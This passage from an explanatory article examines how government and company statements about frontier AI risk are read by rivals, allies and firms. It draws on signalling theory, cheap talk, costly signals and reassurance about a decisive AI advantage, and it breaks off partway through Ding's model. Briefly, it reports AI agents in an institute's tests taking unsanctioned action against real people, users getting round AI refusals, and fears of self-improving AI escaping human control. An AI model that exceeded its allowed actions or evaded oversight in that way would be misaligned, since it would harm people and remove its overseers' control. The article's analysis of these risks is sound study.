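# Government signalling about AI risk and its effect on other states and companies

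## What is a government signal about AI risk?

A government signal about AI risk is anything a government says, publishes, does or noticeably omits from which others infer what it knows or believes about AI's capabilities and dangers, or what it plans to do about them. Signals can be deliberate or accidental. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. The theory of signalling comes from economics. In 1973 Michael Spence described how job applicants, who know their own abilities, try to show them to employers who cannot observe them directly. Scholars of international relations used the same idea to study how states threaten and reassure one another.

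A single government signal can contain a warning, the evidence behind it and a policy proposal. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of lawmakers that AI might be nearing the point where it improves itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him on "a dangerous tipping point". The danger he had in mind is loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. His main source was the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. Its directors had briefed him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he asked them to publish that afternoon. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the institute believes, but is not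 certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

An official in Beijing could take this as news about American companies. Two days earlier Burnham had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research, so a warning that self-improvement is close might be based on systems nobody outside those companies has seen. That would alarm a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a state would risk even nuclear war to stop an opponent gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the opponent's AI were visibly improving itself. It also gives reasons to doubt this, including that policymakers may dismiss the whole idea as science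 fiction.

An allied government could instead take the signal as an invitation to cooperate, since Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise and promised proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. The United States is also an ally, but President Trump had posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and an official in Washington might conclude that Britain was preparing rules for American firms.

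A company could conclude from Burnham's wording that cooperation is voluntary, since he *asked* developers to be transparent and *offered* them independent evaluation. The bill he promoted the same day tightens cyber security rules for essential services and data centres, and the government's summary of it includes no duty to submit models for testing. Companies already knew that they could refuse. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had covered reports that the two firms might keep new models from the institute.

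In the terms of signalling theory, Britain is the sender here, and the rival, the allies and the company are receivers. Receivers often most want to know something about the sender that they cannot observe, which theorists call its type. For a company, the relevant type might be whether Burnham's government would legislate if developers ignored it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a graver hypothetical case, in which the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all others and keep that position. Its type would then be how far it wanted to use that lead to threaten its rivals' survival. Patell and Guest point out that real governments change because officials leave or change their minds, whereas standard models treat type as fixed.

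### Forms and contents

Governments signal in several ways. The most familiar is speech, such as Burnham's warning and Trump's post. Speech is often cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by saying it or by going back on it, whereas a costly signal involves a loss that would deter a sender who did not mean it.

When a government publishes evidence, receivers can examine it. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, for example, disclosed a failure in the institute's own testing. The institute had run one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models that had access to the open internet, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

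Laws and budgets are also signals, whether or not anyone designed them as messages. In June 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Fortune (2026) quoted one company's public reply that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", and suggested that the ban might vindicate China's pursuit of technological self-sufficiency. Some of the audience thus treated the ban as evidence about the reliability of American suppliers. Receivers can draw similar inferences from spending. The American counterpart of Britain's AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News, and a receiver may learn more about the two governments' priorities from that ratio than from their speeches.

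A government can also send a signal by withholding information. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but chose not to release it, which left companies and foreign governments to guess at its contents.

A signal's content is separate from its form, and can concern what AI can do, its dangers or the sender's intentions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of trends since it began evaluating models in November 2023, presents test results on what AI can do. On danger, the British minister Narayan (2026) stated in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that many experts take the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously. Trump signals intentions when he makes winning the AI race against China a national priority. Burnham's statement contained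 all three kinds of content, which largely explains why its receivers could react differently. Beijing focused on capability, and the allies on intention. A safety researcher would probably have focused on the passage on danger and on the institute's admission, which The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

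### Signals that nobody meant to send

Senders do not control everything that receivers learn from them. *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence?* (Fatima, Desouza and colleagues, 2021) makes this point using national AI strategies, the long planning documents that 34 countries had issued by January 2020. It treats each plan as a signal, the government as its sender, and citizens, other states, research centres and bodies such as the OECD as receivers. It sorts the plans' contents by whether the government meant to convey them and whether they were true. The examples below come from this paper and from *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, the team's shorter account of the work for Brookings.

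| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | *Traditional signal:* a plan gives the accurate sum invested in AI research | *Opportunistic signal:* a plan promises citizens a part in AI policy where they have little part in any policy |
| **Unintended** | *Inadvertent disclosure:* heavy planned spending on infrastructure reveals that the country lacks it | *Mixed signal:* a plan declares that AI systems use anonymised public data, and they do not |

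To judge whether the plans were truthful, Fatima and colleagues compared them with conditions in each country. They reduced 53 measures to five groups: democracy, effective government, orientation to reform, political participation and the technical environment. They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that occur with an outcome instead of testing one condition at a time.

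Democracies were more likely than other states to prioritise AI ethics and governance, especially democracies with a weaker technology base. The paper's tentative explanation is that these countries are catching up and also want legal defences against AI from abroad. Democracy on its own correlates only weakly with attention to algorithmic ethics and to AI governance (0.21 for each), so the finding depends on combinations of conditions. Democratic governments also said they would use AI to serve citizens, but conditions in their countries gave little support to that promise, so the paper classifies it as an opportunistic signal.

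That label is too strong, because poor conditions show only that a government was unlikely to deliver, not that it knew its promise was false. The plan may simply have been ambitious. The same team's later paper, *Interpreting national artificial intelligence plans* (Fatima, Desouza and colleagues, 2022), raises a more useful question for a receiver, which is whether the country has the resources to carry out its plan. Broad labels such as "democratic" are also not enough to predict what a government will emphasise. A newer text analysis, LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures*, found that governments combine priorities in more varied ways than the usual American, European and Chinese models suggest.

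The 2021 study measured senders. It contains no test of what any receiver came to believe, and for that a different tool is needed.

### How a signal changes a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a reasonable person should revise a probability on receiving evidence. Suppose a rival government gives a probability of 30% to the claim that a dangerous AI capability is near. It thinks the sender would issue a warning with probability 0.8 if the claim were true, and with probability 0.4 if it were false, perhaps because the sender is nervous or wants support for a new law. Then the warning arrives. Writing $C$ for the claim and $W$ for the warning:

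$$P(C \mid W) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.52} \approx 0.46$$

In 100 situations like this one, the capability would be near in 30, and the sender would warn in 24 of those. It would not be near in the other 70, but the sender would still warn in 28 of them. Of the 52 warnings, 24 would be correct, or about 46%. This percentage is the receiver's posterior belief, the probability it gives to the claim after taking the signal into account.

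If the rival instead thinks the sender would warn with probability 0.8 *whether or not* the claim is true, the calculation becomes 0.24 divided by 0.80, and the belief stays at 30%. Even a sincere, detailed and correct warning gives the rival no evidence in this case, because the rival thought it equally likely either way. A warning's effect on belief depends on the ratio between the two probabilities of warning, which is 2 to 1 in the first case and 1 to 1 in the second.

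Two sensible receivers can therefore also draw different conclusions from the same warning. An ally that starts from the same 30%, but thinks the sender would issue a false alarm only 10% of the time, ends at about 77%. A rival that suspects the sender of hiding real breakthroughs and announcing false ones might put the chance of a warning at 40% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. The warning would then lower its belief to about 18%. By the same arithmetic, the absence of a warning in the original example should lower the rival's belief from 30% to 12.5%.

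The numbers are invented to illustrate where to look for the cause when a warning has little effect. The receiver's view of the sender's habits matters as much as the content of the warning.

### From belief to choice

A warning can change a rival's beliefs without changing its choices. Suppose a crash research programme would use 4 units of whatever the rival values, and would return 10 if the capability is near and nothing otherwise. The programme is worthwhile if the rival thinks the chance that the capability is near is above 40%, so a warning that raises its estimate from 30% to 46% would lead it to start. If the programme used 5 units instead, the threshold would be 50%, and the same warning would raise the estimate by the same amount without changing anything an outsider could see.

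Choices can also change while beliefs stay the same. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a hazard and a competitor that must then judge how advanced the laboratory is. In a range of cases, the competitor's belief about the laboratory's progress settles exactly where speeding up and waiting are equally valuable to it. If someone then pays laboratories more to report hazards, warnings become more frequent and the competitor speeds up after a larger share of them, but its belief does not change. The payment encourages more advanced laboratories to report, which would raise the belief, but the greater risk of a race deters just enough of them to keep it the same. This exact balance holds only if all competitors are indifferent between speeding up and waiting at the same belief. If their costs differ, the belief rises, but by less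 than it would if competitors did not react. In both cases, an analyst who tracked only beliefs would miss much of the effect.

In practice, the analyst sees choices but not the beliefs behind them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began a project to help defenders repair the flaws. Soon afterwards OpenAI expanded its own programme of trusted access for cyber security work. That programme had been running since February, however, and Anthropic had published performance figures alongside its warning, so a competitor could have responded to those figures rather than the warning. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether the disclosure altered OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI's motive is clearer in another case only because the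 company reported that it had started work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Tracing a response to a particular signal is harder still because governments rarely send one signal at a time. Burnham's warning came with the institute's letter, a bill, talks with company heads and a reminder of £500 million in new funding for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. If a developer gives the institute a new model next spring, any of these could be the reason, as could the developer's own commercial interests.

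### When a company speaks

The Mythos model and the warning about it came from a company, yet The Next Web reported Chinese anxiety about Mythos in the run-up to Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in September. Patell and Guest give three reasons why a rival might treat a company's announcement as its government's signal. The first is that the government can buy what the company builds, and the Pentagon has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The second is that the company and the government may become closer in future. The third is that a rival may believe in close links that do not exist. They cite Xiao's finding that, after the AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently connected Google DeepMind's abilities with American state power, although DeepMind was a London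 laboratory with an American parent company.

There is good evidence that Chinese observers also see the gap between the US government and AI companies. One commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* treated the model's restricted release as a bet on Anthropic's own doctrine of responsible AI. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* covers Anthropic's refusal to give the US military blanket permission to use its models. It reports that the most common Chinese reading was that a rift between Washington and Silicon Valley had exposed an instability in American AI. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes how politicians were also losing patience with AI leaders and their public statements.

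A receiver has reason to treat a company's claims about capability and intention separately. The capability claims are evidence of what the state could have, because a government can usually obtain what a firm on its territory has built. The claims about intention are much weaker evidence of what the state intends, since a promise of restraint from Anthropic, for example, does not bind the White House. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that private firms may have interests at odds with those of the countries where they are based.

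## When is a government's word on AI risk believable?

Governments, like companies, have interests at stake when they talk about AI. Burnham may want developers to accept more outside testing than they would choose, and a developer who knows this has reason to wonder whether he is overstating the danger. A rival government has a similar doubt when the United States promises restraint. Anyone judging such statements can ask how far the government's interests differ from their own and what it would lose by misleading them.

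### What words can convey when they cost nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a sender can convey by cheap talk alone. In their model, the sender knows something the receiver does not and can say anything before the receiver acts. Nobody can check or punish a lie, but each side knows what the other wants.

Suppose the danger from a new AI model is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A government knows the value, and a company chooses how cautiously to respond on the same scale. The company wants its response to match the danger exactly, while the government wants the response to be 0.1 higher. This gap is the government's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the company's response and the one that side wanted, so large errors hurt much more than small ones.

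An exact figure for the danger would not be believable, because the government has a reason to exaggerate it. If the danger is 0.5 and the company takes reports at face value, the government can get the response it wants by reporting 0.6. The company would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the government would report 0.7, and so on.

A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose the government says only "low" or "high", and switches from one word to the other at a cutoff $x$. A company that hears "low" knows that the danger is between 0 and $x$, so its best response is the midpoint, $x/2$. If it hears "high", its best response is $(1+x)/2$. At a danger of exactly $x$ the government must be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise it would want to switch somewhere else. It wants a response of $x + 0.1$, which must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

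$$x + 0.1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right) = \frac{1+2x}{4}, \qquad \text{so } x = 0.3$$

The company responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. If the danger is 0.2, the government wants a response of 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the government has no reason to lie and say "high".

For any other bias $b$, the cutoff is $0.5 - 2b$. As the bias grows, the "low" range shrinks, and it disappears at 0.25. The government would then say "high" whatever it knew, and the company would learn nothing. When the bias is 0.1, adding a third word such as "medium" would not help. The government must be indifferent between the two neighbouring words at each cutoff, which makes each range 0.4 wider than the one below it. Three ranges would therefore need a scale at least 1.2 long, but the scale has length 1.

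Even two words reduce the company's error. A company that heard nothing would respond with 0.5, and its squared error would average about 0.083. With the two words, the average falls to about 0.031. This is the best case, because a company might also ignore the government altogether, and the government would then have no reason to choose its words carefully. The vagueness hurts the government too, since the company's errors move the response away from what the government wants. Both would do better if the government could bind itself to tell the exact truth.

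A government known to favour caution is more informative when it calls a danger "low" than when it calls it "high", because "low" narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide and "high" only to a range 0.7 wide. An ally that wants about as much caution as Britain does could learn a good deal from a private conversation with Burnham, but a rival that suspects him of trying to slow it down might learn nothing from the same words.

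### Paying to be believed

A sender can overcome some of these limits by giving up something of value to make its statement. Suppose two governments each threaten to fight over a piece of territory. Being believed is worth 10 to the government that means it, because it values the territory highly, and 4 to the government that is bluffing. If making the threat requires giving up something worth 6, only the government that means it gains by threatening, so a rival can believe the threat.

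In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon set out two ways a government can make its word believable. It can sink costs, which means spending something up front that it cannot recover. Or it can tie its hands by making a pledge that harms it only if it breaks the pledge. The usual way to tie hands is to create audience costs, where a leader commits in public and voters or other governments punish the leader for backing down. An honest government loses nothing by tying its hands, because it never breaks the pledge.

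Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) points out that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on what the sender does later. Sunk costs fall immediately, whatever the sender does afterwards, whereas tied hands impose a cost only in future, and only if the sender reneges. The other two combinations of these properties give two more mechanisms, which Quek calls instalment costs and reducible costs. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applied all four to AI and is the source of the examples in the table.

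| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of the sender's later conduct | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | Now | None | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| **Instalment** | Later | None | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres, year after year |
| **Tied hands** | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
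| **Reducible** | Now | The sender recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

Quek's example of instalment costs is an American nuclear base abroad. Equipping existing airbases to hold nuclear weapons cost $384 million in total, and he estimates that maintaining a single NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year. An ally that sees the base can count on both the money already spent and the money still to come. It may discount the future spending, though, because that spending is some way off and the United States might stop paying.

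A government that builds bomb shelters incurs a reducible cost. The shelters are expensive, but they make a war less damaging, which offsets part of the expense for a government that really is prepared to fight. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantánamo, and Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Both steps made the American threat to fight easier to believe because they reduced the harm the United States would suffer in a war, though they did not make victory more likely.

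Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All of them read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. He assigned each person at random to one kind of cost, and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

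| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tied hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Instalment** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than none. Average credibility fell slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. This fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. If the pattern holds for AI, a government that gives its testing institute a token budget may be believed no more than one that only makes a speech. Reducible costs were the exception and raised credibility at both the low and high levels. Instalment costs did worst, with no statistically significant gain over a free threat even when the cost was high.

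People seem to find costless threats more credible than the strict theory predicts. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of people found a costless threat credible, close to the 51% and 56% whom such threats had deterred in Quek's earlier games.

Comparing the rows with one another requires caution. All four descriptions of a free threat meant that X paid nothing, yet the average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments, so the wording alone must have affected the ratings considerably. The participants were also members of the public judging threats of war involving imaginary countries. Quek cites other work in which a sample of elites responded to costly signals much as the public did, but nobody in his study judged a promise, which is what a government makes when it says it will use AI responsibly.

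### Applying the theory to AI

*Decoding Intentions* looked at three cases: signals about military AI and autonomous weapons, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects human rights and privacy, and AI companies' decisions on how to release large language models. CSET concludes that costly signals can help prevent misperception, but it defines them as acts that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. This definition covers tied hands but not a testing facility, which costs the same whether or not the government that built it keeps its word.

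Some of the examples are also hard to place in one category. CSET counts licensing rules for AI algorithms as a sunk cost, but a licensing system costs money every year, and a later government can repeal the rules. Investment in interpretable models is a reducible cost only if the benefits depend on keeping a promise. A state that planned to misuse AI would also benefit from understanding its own models, so the investment is weak evidence of good intentions, though better evidence that the state takes accidents seriously.

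CSET identifies other limits. Signals can be costly by accident. For example, American statements about democratic AI may strain relations with partners who do not share those values, and they expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Companies may also view costs differently from governments and from companies in other countries, so a sacrifice that seems large to American officials may seem routine to others. Sending several signals at once can help or hurt, depending on whether they are consistent.

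CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends coupling what governments say with what companies say and do. It also warns that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. It advises policymakers to rehearse signals in exercises with allies and competitors, so they can learn before a crisis how others interpret them.

### Why promises are harder to believe than threats

Most signalling theory grew out of the study of threats. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that lessons from threats do not transfer well to reassurance. In coercive bargaining, a state wants to seem more willing to fight than it may be so that an opponent will concede something, whereas in reassurance it wants to seem less hostile than it may be so that others will leave it alone.

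A state has reason to reassure others only if they can protect themselves in ways that hurt it. For example, China could respond to a growing American lead in AI by sabotaging data centres, which gives the United States a reason to reassure it. Yoder adds that the state being reassured must be unsure of the other's goals, and that those goals must not be too hostile. A very aggressive state would rather take what it wants now than wait and pretend its goals are milder.

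His argument that reassurance is harder starts with shifts in power. While a rising state is weak, it has good reason to behave well, whatever it plans to do later. China cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, but it would have done so even if it intended to overturn them, because cooperating let it grow without opposition. American observers could therefore conclude little from its behaviour. Growing power makes threats more believable, because a rising state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing once it is stronger. With AI, the United States could be in the position China was in then, asking others to judge from its current behaviour how it would act with far more power.

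Honest reassurance is also risky, because a country that cuts its forces to calm one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to all the others. Even peaceful states therefore hesitate, and hostile states can easily copy their small gestures. Resolute states do not have this problem, because the weapons they buy to make a threat credible are also useful if they have to carry it out. This makes much military spending a reducible cost in Quek's sense. If the United States limited the training of new AI models to reassure China, the limit would resemble a cut in forces, because it would also help every other competitor.

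Tying hands would solve this if audiences punished broken promises as they punish empty threats. Yoder doubts that they do. Voters often care about looking strong, and may forgive or even applaud a leader who withdraws a concession to a rival. Experiments have found that audiences punish broken assurances less than empty threats, or not at all. Patell and Guest cite a more encouraging survey experiment, set in East Asia, from which Takei (2025) concluded that these audience costs can make assurances credible. The findings are compatible if audiences do punish broken assurances, but less than empty threats. Allies might punish a broken promise too, but only if they disapprove of the change and can leave without serious harm to themselves.

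Yoder's last obstacle is that receivers often cannot tell what motivates a hostile-looking act. China could be making its claims in the South China Sea for natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States would worry much more about some of these motives than others, so China has reason to claim a harmless one even if it is not the real one. Nazi Germany did this in the 1930s, when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. States that make threats have less reason to hide their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they care about most.

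AI makes this ambiguity worse. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military uses of AI are closely integrated and often functionally identical. A government can truthfully say that its huge new data centre will serve hospitals and banks, and its rival will still not know what else the centre is for. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and firms form a cartel to enforce visible differences between civilian and military AI, such as separate hardware for military systems.

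Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. For example, a declining state can test a rising one by giving it more freedom in a particular region and watching what it does. The declining state can also apply mild containment however the rising state behaves, which lowers the reward for pretending to be friendly. Alliances, transparency and international institutions can also help, but only under limited conditions.

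### A leader that promises not to abuse its lead

The most demanding promise is the one in Patell and Guest's hypothetical case, that the United States would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten its rivals' survival. They are unsure such an advantage is possible, but think fear of one could be enough to provoke a preventive war.

They identify two problems that make the promise unusually hard to believe. The *power shift* problem is that today's costs and behaviour may mean little once the advantage arrives. A penalty of many billions of dollars might deter a government now but be trivial once AI has made its country's economy several times larger. The *type shift* problem is that a government's type can change, and the prospect of domination might cause that change.

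Their model shows why sunk costs fail to signal restraint. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack before the United States gains its advantage. Suppose each side would lose 5 in a preventive war, and domination would be worth an extra 20 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. These figures are invented, but the result does not depend on them. A restrained United States would accept a loss of up to 5 to send a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 25, because peace saves it the 5 and lets it gain the 20. Any loss large enough to deter an aggressive United States from sending the signal would therefore also deter a restrained one.

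Here the dishonest sender has more to gain from being believed, whereas the honest sender did in the earlier example of two governments threatening to fight over territory. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since honest and dishonest senders both bear them whatever they do later.

Tying hands can work without signalling whether a government is aggressive. If the United States would lose at least 20 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive government would prefer to keep it. The rival would then be safe, but it would not learn which type of government it faced, because both types would make the promise. A promise could reveal the government's type only if an aggressive state would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it could not use.

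A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments could lose the ability to punish the breach at all. Patell and Guest think damage to its reputation would still be some penalty for the United States, which might prefer being an admired leader to ruling by force, but they doubt that this would be enough on its own.

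They also quantify the type shift problem. If the rival would lose 50 from being dominated and 5 from war, it should attack when it thinks the chance of domination is above 10% (5/50). A rival that fully trusts today's president may still think the chance of a worse successor is higher than that. But the argument applies only to signals that reveal present intentions. A penalty that would deter an aggressive government today would also deter one that became aggressive later, unless its desire for aggression had grown or the penalty had weakened. Binding promises are therefore much less vulnerable to a change of government than promises that rely on sincerity.

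Reducible costs are more promising because they do not depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could put something valuable in escrow with a third party, who would return it only if the United States kept its word. Money is a poor choice, because an aggressive government could wait until it had been repaid and then break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest computing power instead. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

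However, nobody knows how much a dominant power would have to put at stake to be deterred, and that amount might be politically impossible. The dominant power might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce that risk by destroying them at the first sign of an attack, so the United States would have to strike the host at the same time as its own main target.

The most complete solution would be a foreclosure guarantee, an arrangement that makes abuse impossible rather than only deterring it. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapon, or that had them but refused to use them for domination even when ordered to. A rival could then feel secure regardless of who was president.

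No one can yet provide such a guarantee. Developers cannot reliably make AI systems refuse requests, because users often find ways round the refusals. The rival would have to verify that the known systems were harmless and that no secret ones existed. A harmless system might still contribute to research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Making a system's behaviour permanent could also be dangerous, because people might need to correct its goals if something went wrong.

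Patell and Guest also list steps that the United States could take sooner. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more control over the use of force. They note that the wording of such laws could leave out AI-enabled attacks. A 2014 war powers bill covered operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Private diplomatic assurances are easy to give insincerely, but repeating them over time gives rivals some evidence that American aims have not changed.

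Several of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special safeguards for secret weapons derived from AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think the gain in reassurance would probably be worth that risk, but they give no way to measure either one. A government that had not previously suspected such a programme would also see the trade-off differently.

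### Does a rival's uncertainty help?

*Demonstrating Restraint* bases its case for optimism on rivals' uncertainty. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would abuse one. Each doubt lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that it will be dominated. Suppose the rival will attack if it puts that chance above 10%. If it is sure that the United States will get the advantage, it will hold off only if it puts the chance of abuse at 10% or less. But if it sees a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States gets it if so, the chance of a US advantage is only 30%. The rival can then tolerate a chance of abuse of up to 33%, which is much easier to achieve with imperfect promises. If the rival also expects to catch up eventually, those promises need to last only until it does.

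Sarah Kreps reaches almost the opposite view in the RAND collection. She argues that uncertainty is the main source of danger, because states that cannot judge each other's abilities or intentions assume the worst. Her evidence is the early nuclear age, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other and faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles, so she would prefer rapid development in the open to a long period of secrecy. With open development, governments and leading companies could see how models performed in tests and how much computing power went into them.

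Kreps and colleagues disagree with one another on this. Miles Brundage, who writes the next chapter, thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety to keep up. He also fears that a state might strike first on incomplete information if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

Much of the apparent conflict with Patell and Guest comes from treating two kinds of uncertainty as one. Doubting that AI could ever defeat a nuclear power calms a rival, but being unsure how far ahead the other side has secretly got does not. The calculation above also assumes a rival that weighs probabilities, but a military planner who prepares for the worst case would treat the 30% as 100%. Historical crises cannot show which kind of rival the United States would face, but they give little reason to rely on a calm one.

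Fearon, whose work on tying hands underlies much of this literature, argues in his chapter of the collection that AI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A state could not rehearse a perfect disarming strike in the real world, and its opponent could respond with decoys, random movements and systems disconnected from any network. If rival governments share his doubt, they will need much less reassurance from the United States. Karl Mueller's chapter explains that they may not share it, because leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and a false belief that a disarming strike is near could lead to war just as a true one could. Mueller lists three ways to avert an attack: protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance, which includes rewards such as sharing technology.

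Brundage also thinks that rivals have some interests in common. Neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI systems, and neither wants terrorists to steal them. In Crawford and Sobel's model, cheap talk can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer, so Beijing could learn something from an American warning about a specific accident even if it learned nothing from an American promise not to seek dominance. This holds only as long as Beijing does not suspect that the warning is meant to slow China down.

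### Evidence in place of promises

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the American election of November 2024, Brundage calls for urgent research into how a company or state could demonstrate that its AI work is not a significant danger to others. He proposes making trust in such claims less dependent on what the company or state gives up to support them.

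His standard for "benign" has four parts. Outsiders should be confident that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let them steal the means to do so. The developer's statements about its risks and safeguards should be complete and accurate, and so should its statements about how people are using its technology. Finally, it should have no present plan to harm others deliberately, and if that changed, others should be able to see signs of it early enough to respond.

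The last requirement offers a way around the type shift problem. Patell and Guest look for something that would bind a future American government. Brundage asks for less, because a rival does not need a permanent guarantee if it can count on noticing a change of course in time. Inspectors could provide that warning without knowing anything about a future president's character.

He would first work out what information outsiders need and how a developer could supply it without giving away trade secrets or weakening its security. A neutral auditor might confirm a claim without publishing the evidence behind it. Governments would also have to track large concentrations of computing power, since proof that one project is safe is of little use if another could be hidden elsewhere. He also proposes a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers, who might report a secret data centre or a company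 that showed auditors the wrong model.

His main precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. He suggests starting with pilots in industry, and thinks militaries might eventually test one another's systems. He also acknowledges obstacles. Volkswagen was able to deceive regulators about emissions, even though cars are a much narrower technology than AI. A military might also learn how to prove that its AI was harmless and then decide not to, because it wanted to keep its options open or frighten an opponent.

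The scheme could reassure a rival only if it gave enough warning. Brundage himself writes in the RAND collection that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, so inspectors who took a year to establish that a government had changed its plans would be of little use to the country those plans threatened.

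## Does a warning slow rivals down or speed them up?

A rival can believe a warning about AI and still respond by speeding up. A warning that a new model is dangerous makes rushing look riskier. But it usually also reveals how advanced the sender or its companies have become, which can make rushing look more necessary.

Governments cannot easily warn rivals about the dangers of AI without also revealing its power, because the most alarming abilities tend to appear in the most capable systems. A government that announces that a model can break into banks also tells rivals that such a model exists. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb, where showing that one is possible can make someone else more likely to succeed in building one. He adds that drawing attention to a powerful idea can raise the risk even if the idea is already public.

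### How an honest warning can start a chase

Ding models two competing laboratories to work out when news of progress outweighs news of a hazard. Laboratory A has just finished a safety evaluation. It knows whether the evaluation found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research is advanced, and how much a report would cost it, for example in outside validation. Its competitor, B, knows only how likely each possibility is. In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a hazard. The chance that the laboratory is advanced is 70% if its evaluation found a hazard and 10% if it did not.

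A can publish a warning only if it has evidence of the hazard. The warning proves that the hazard is real but does not directly reveal A's progress. Outside defenders then fix the weakness, and B decides whether to keep to its schedule or speed up, perhaps by starting a training run early.

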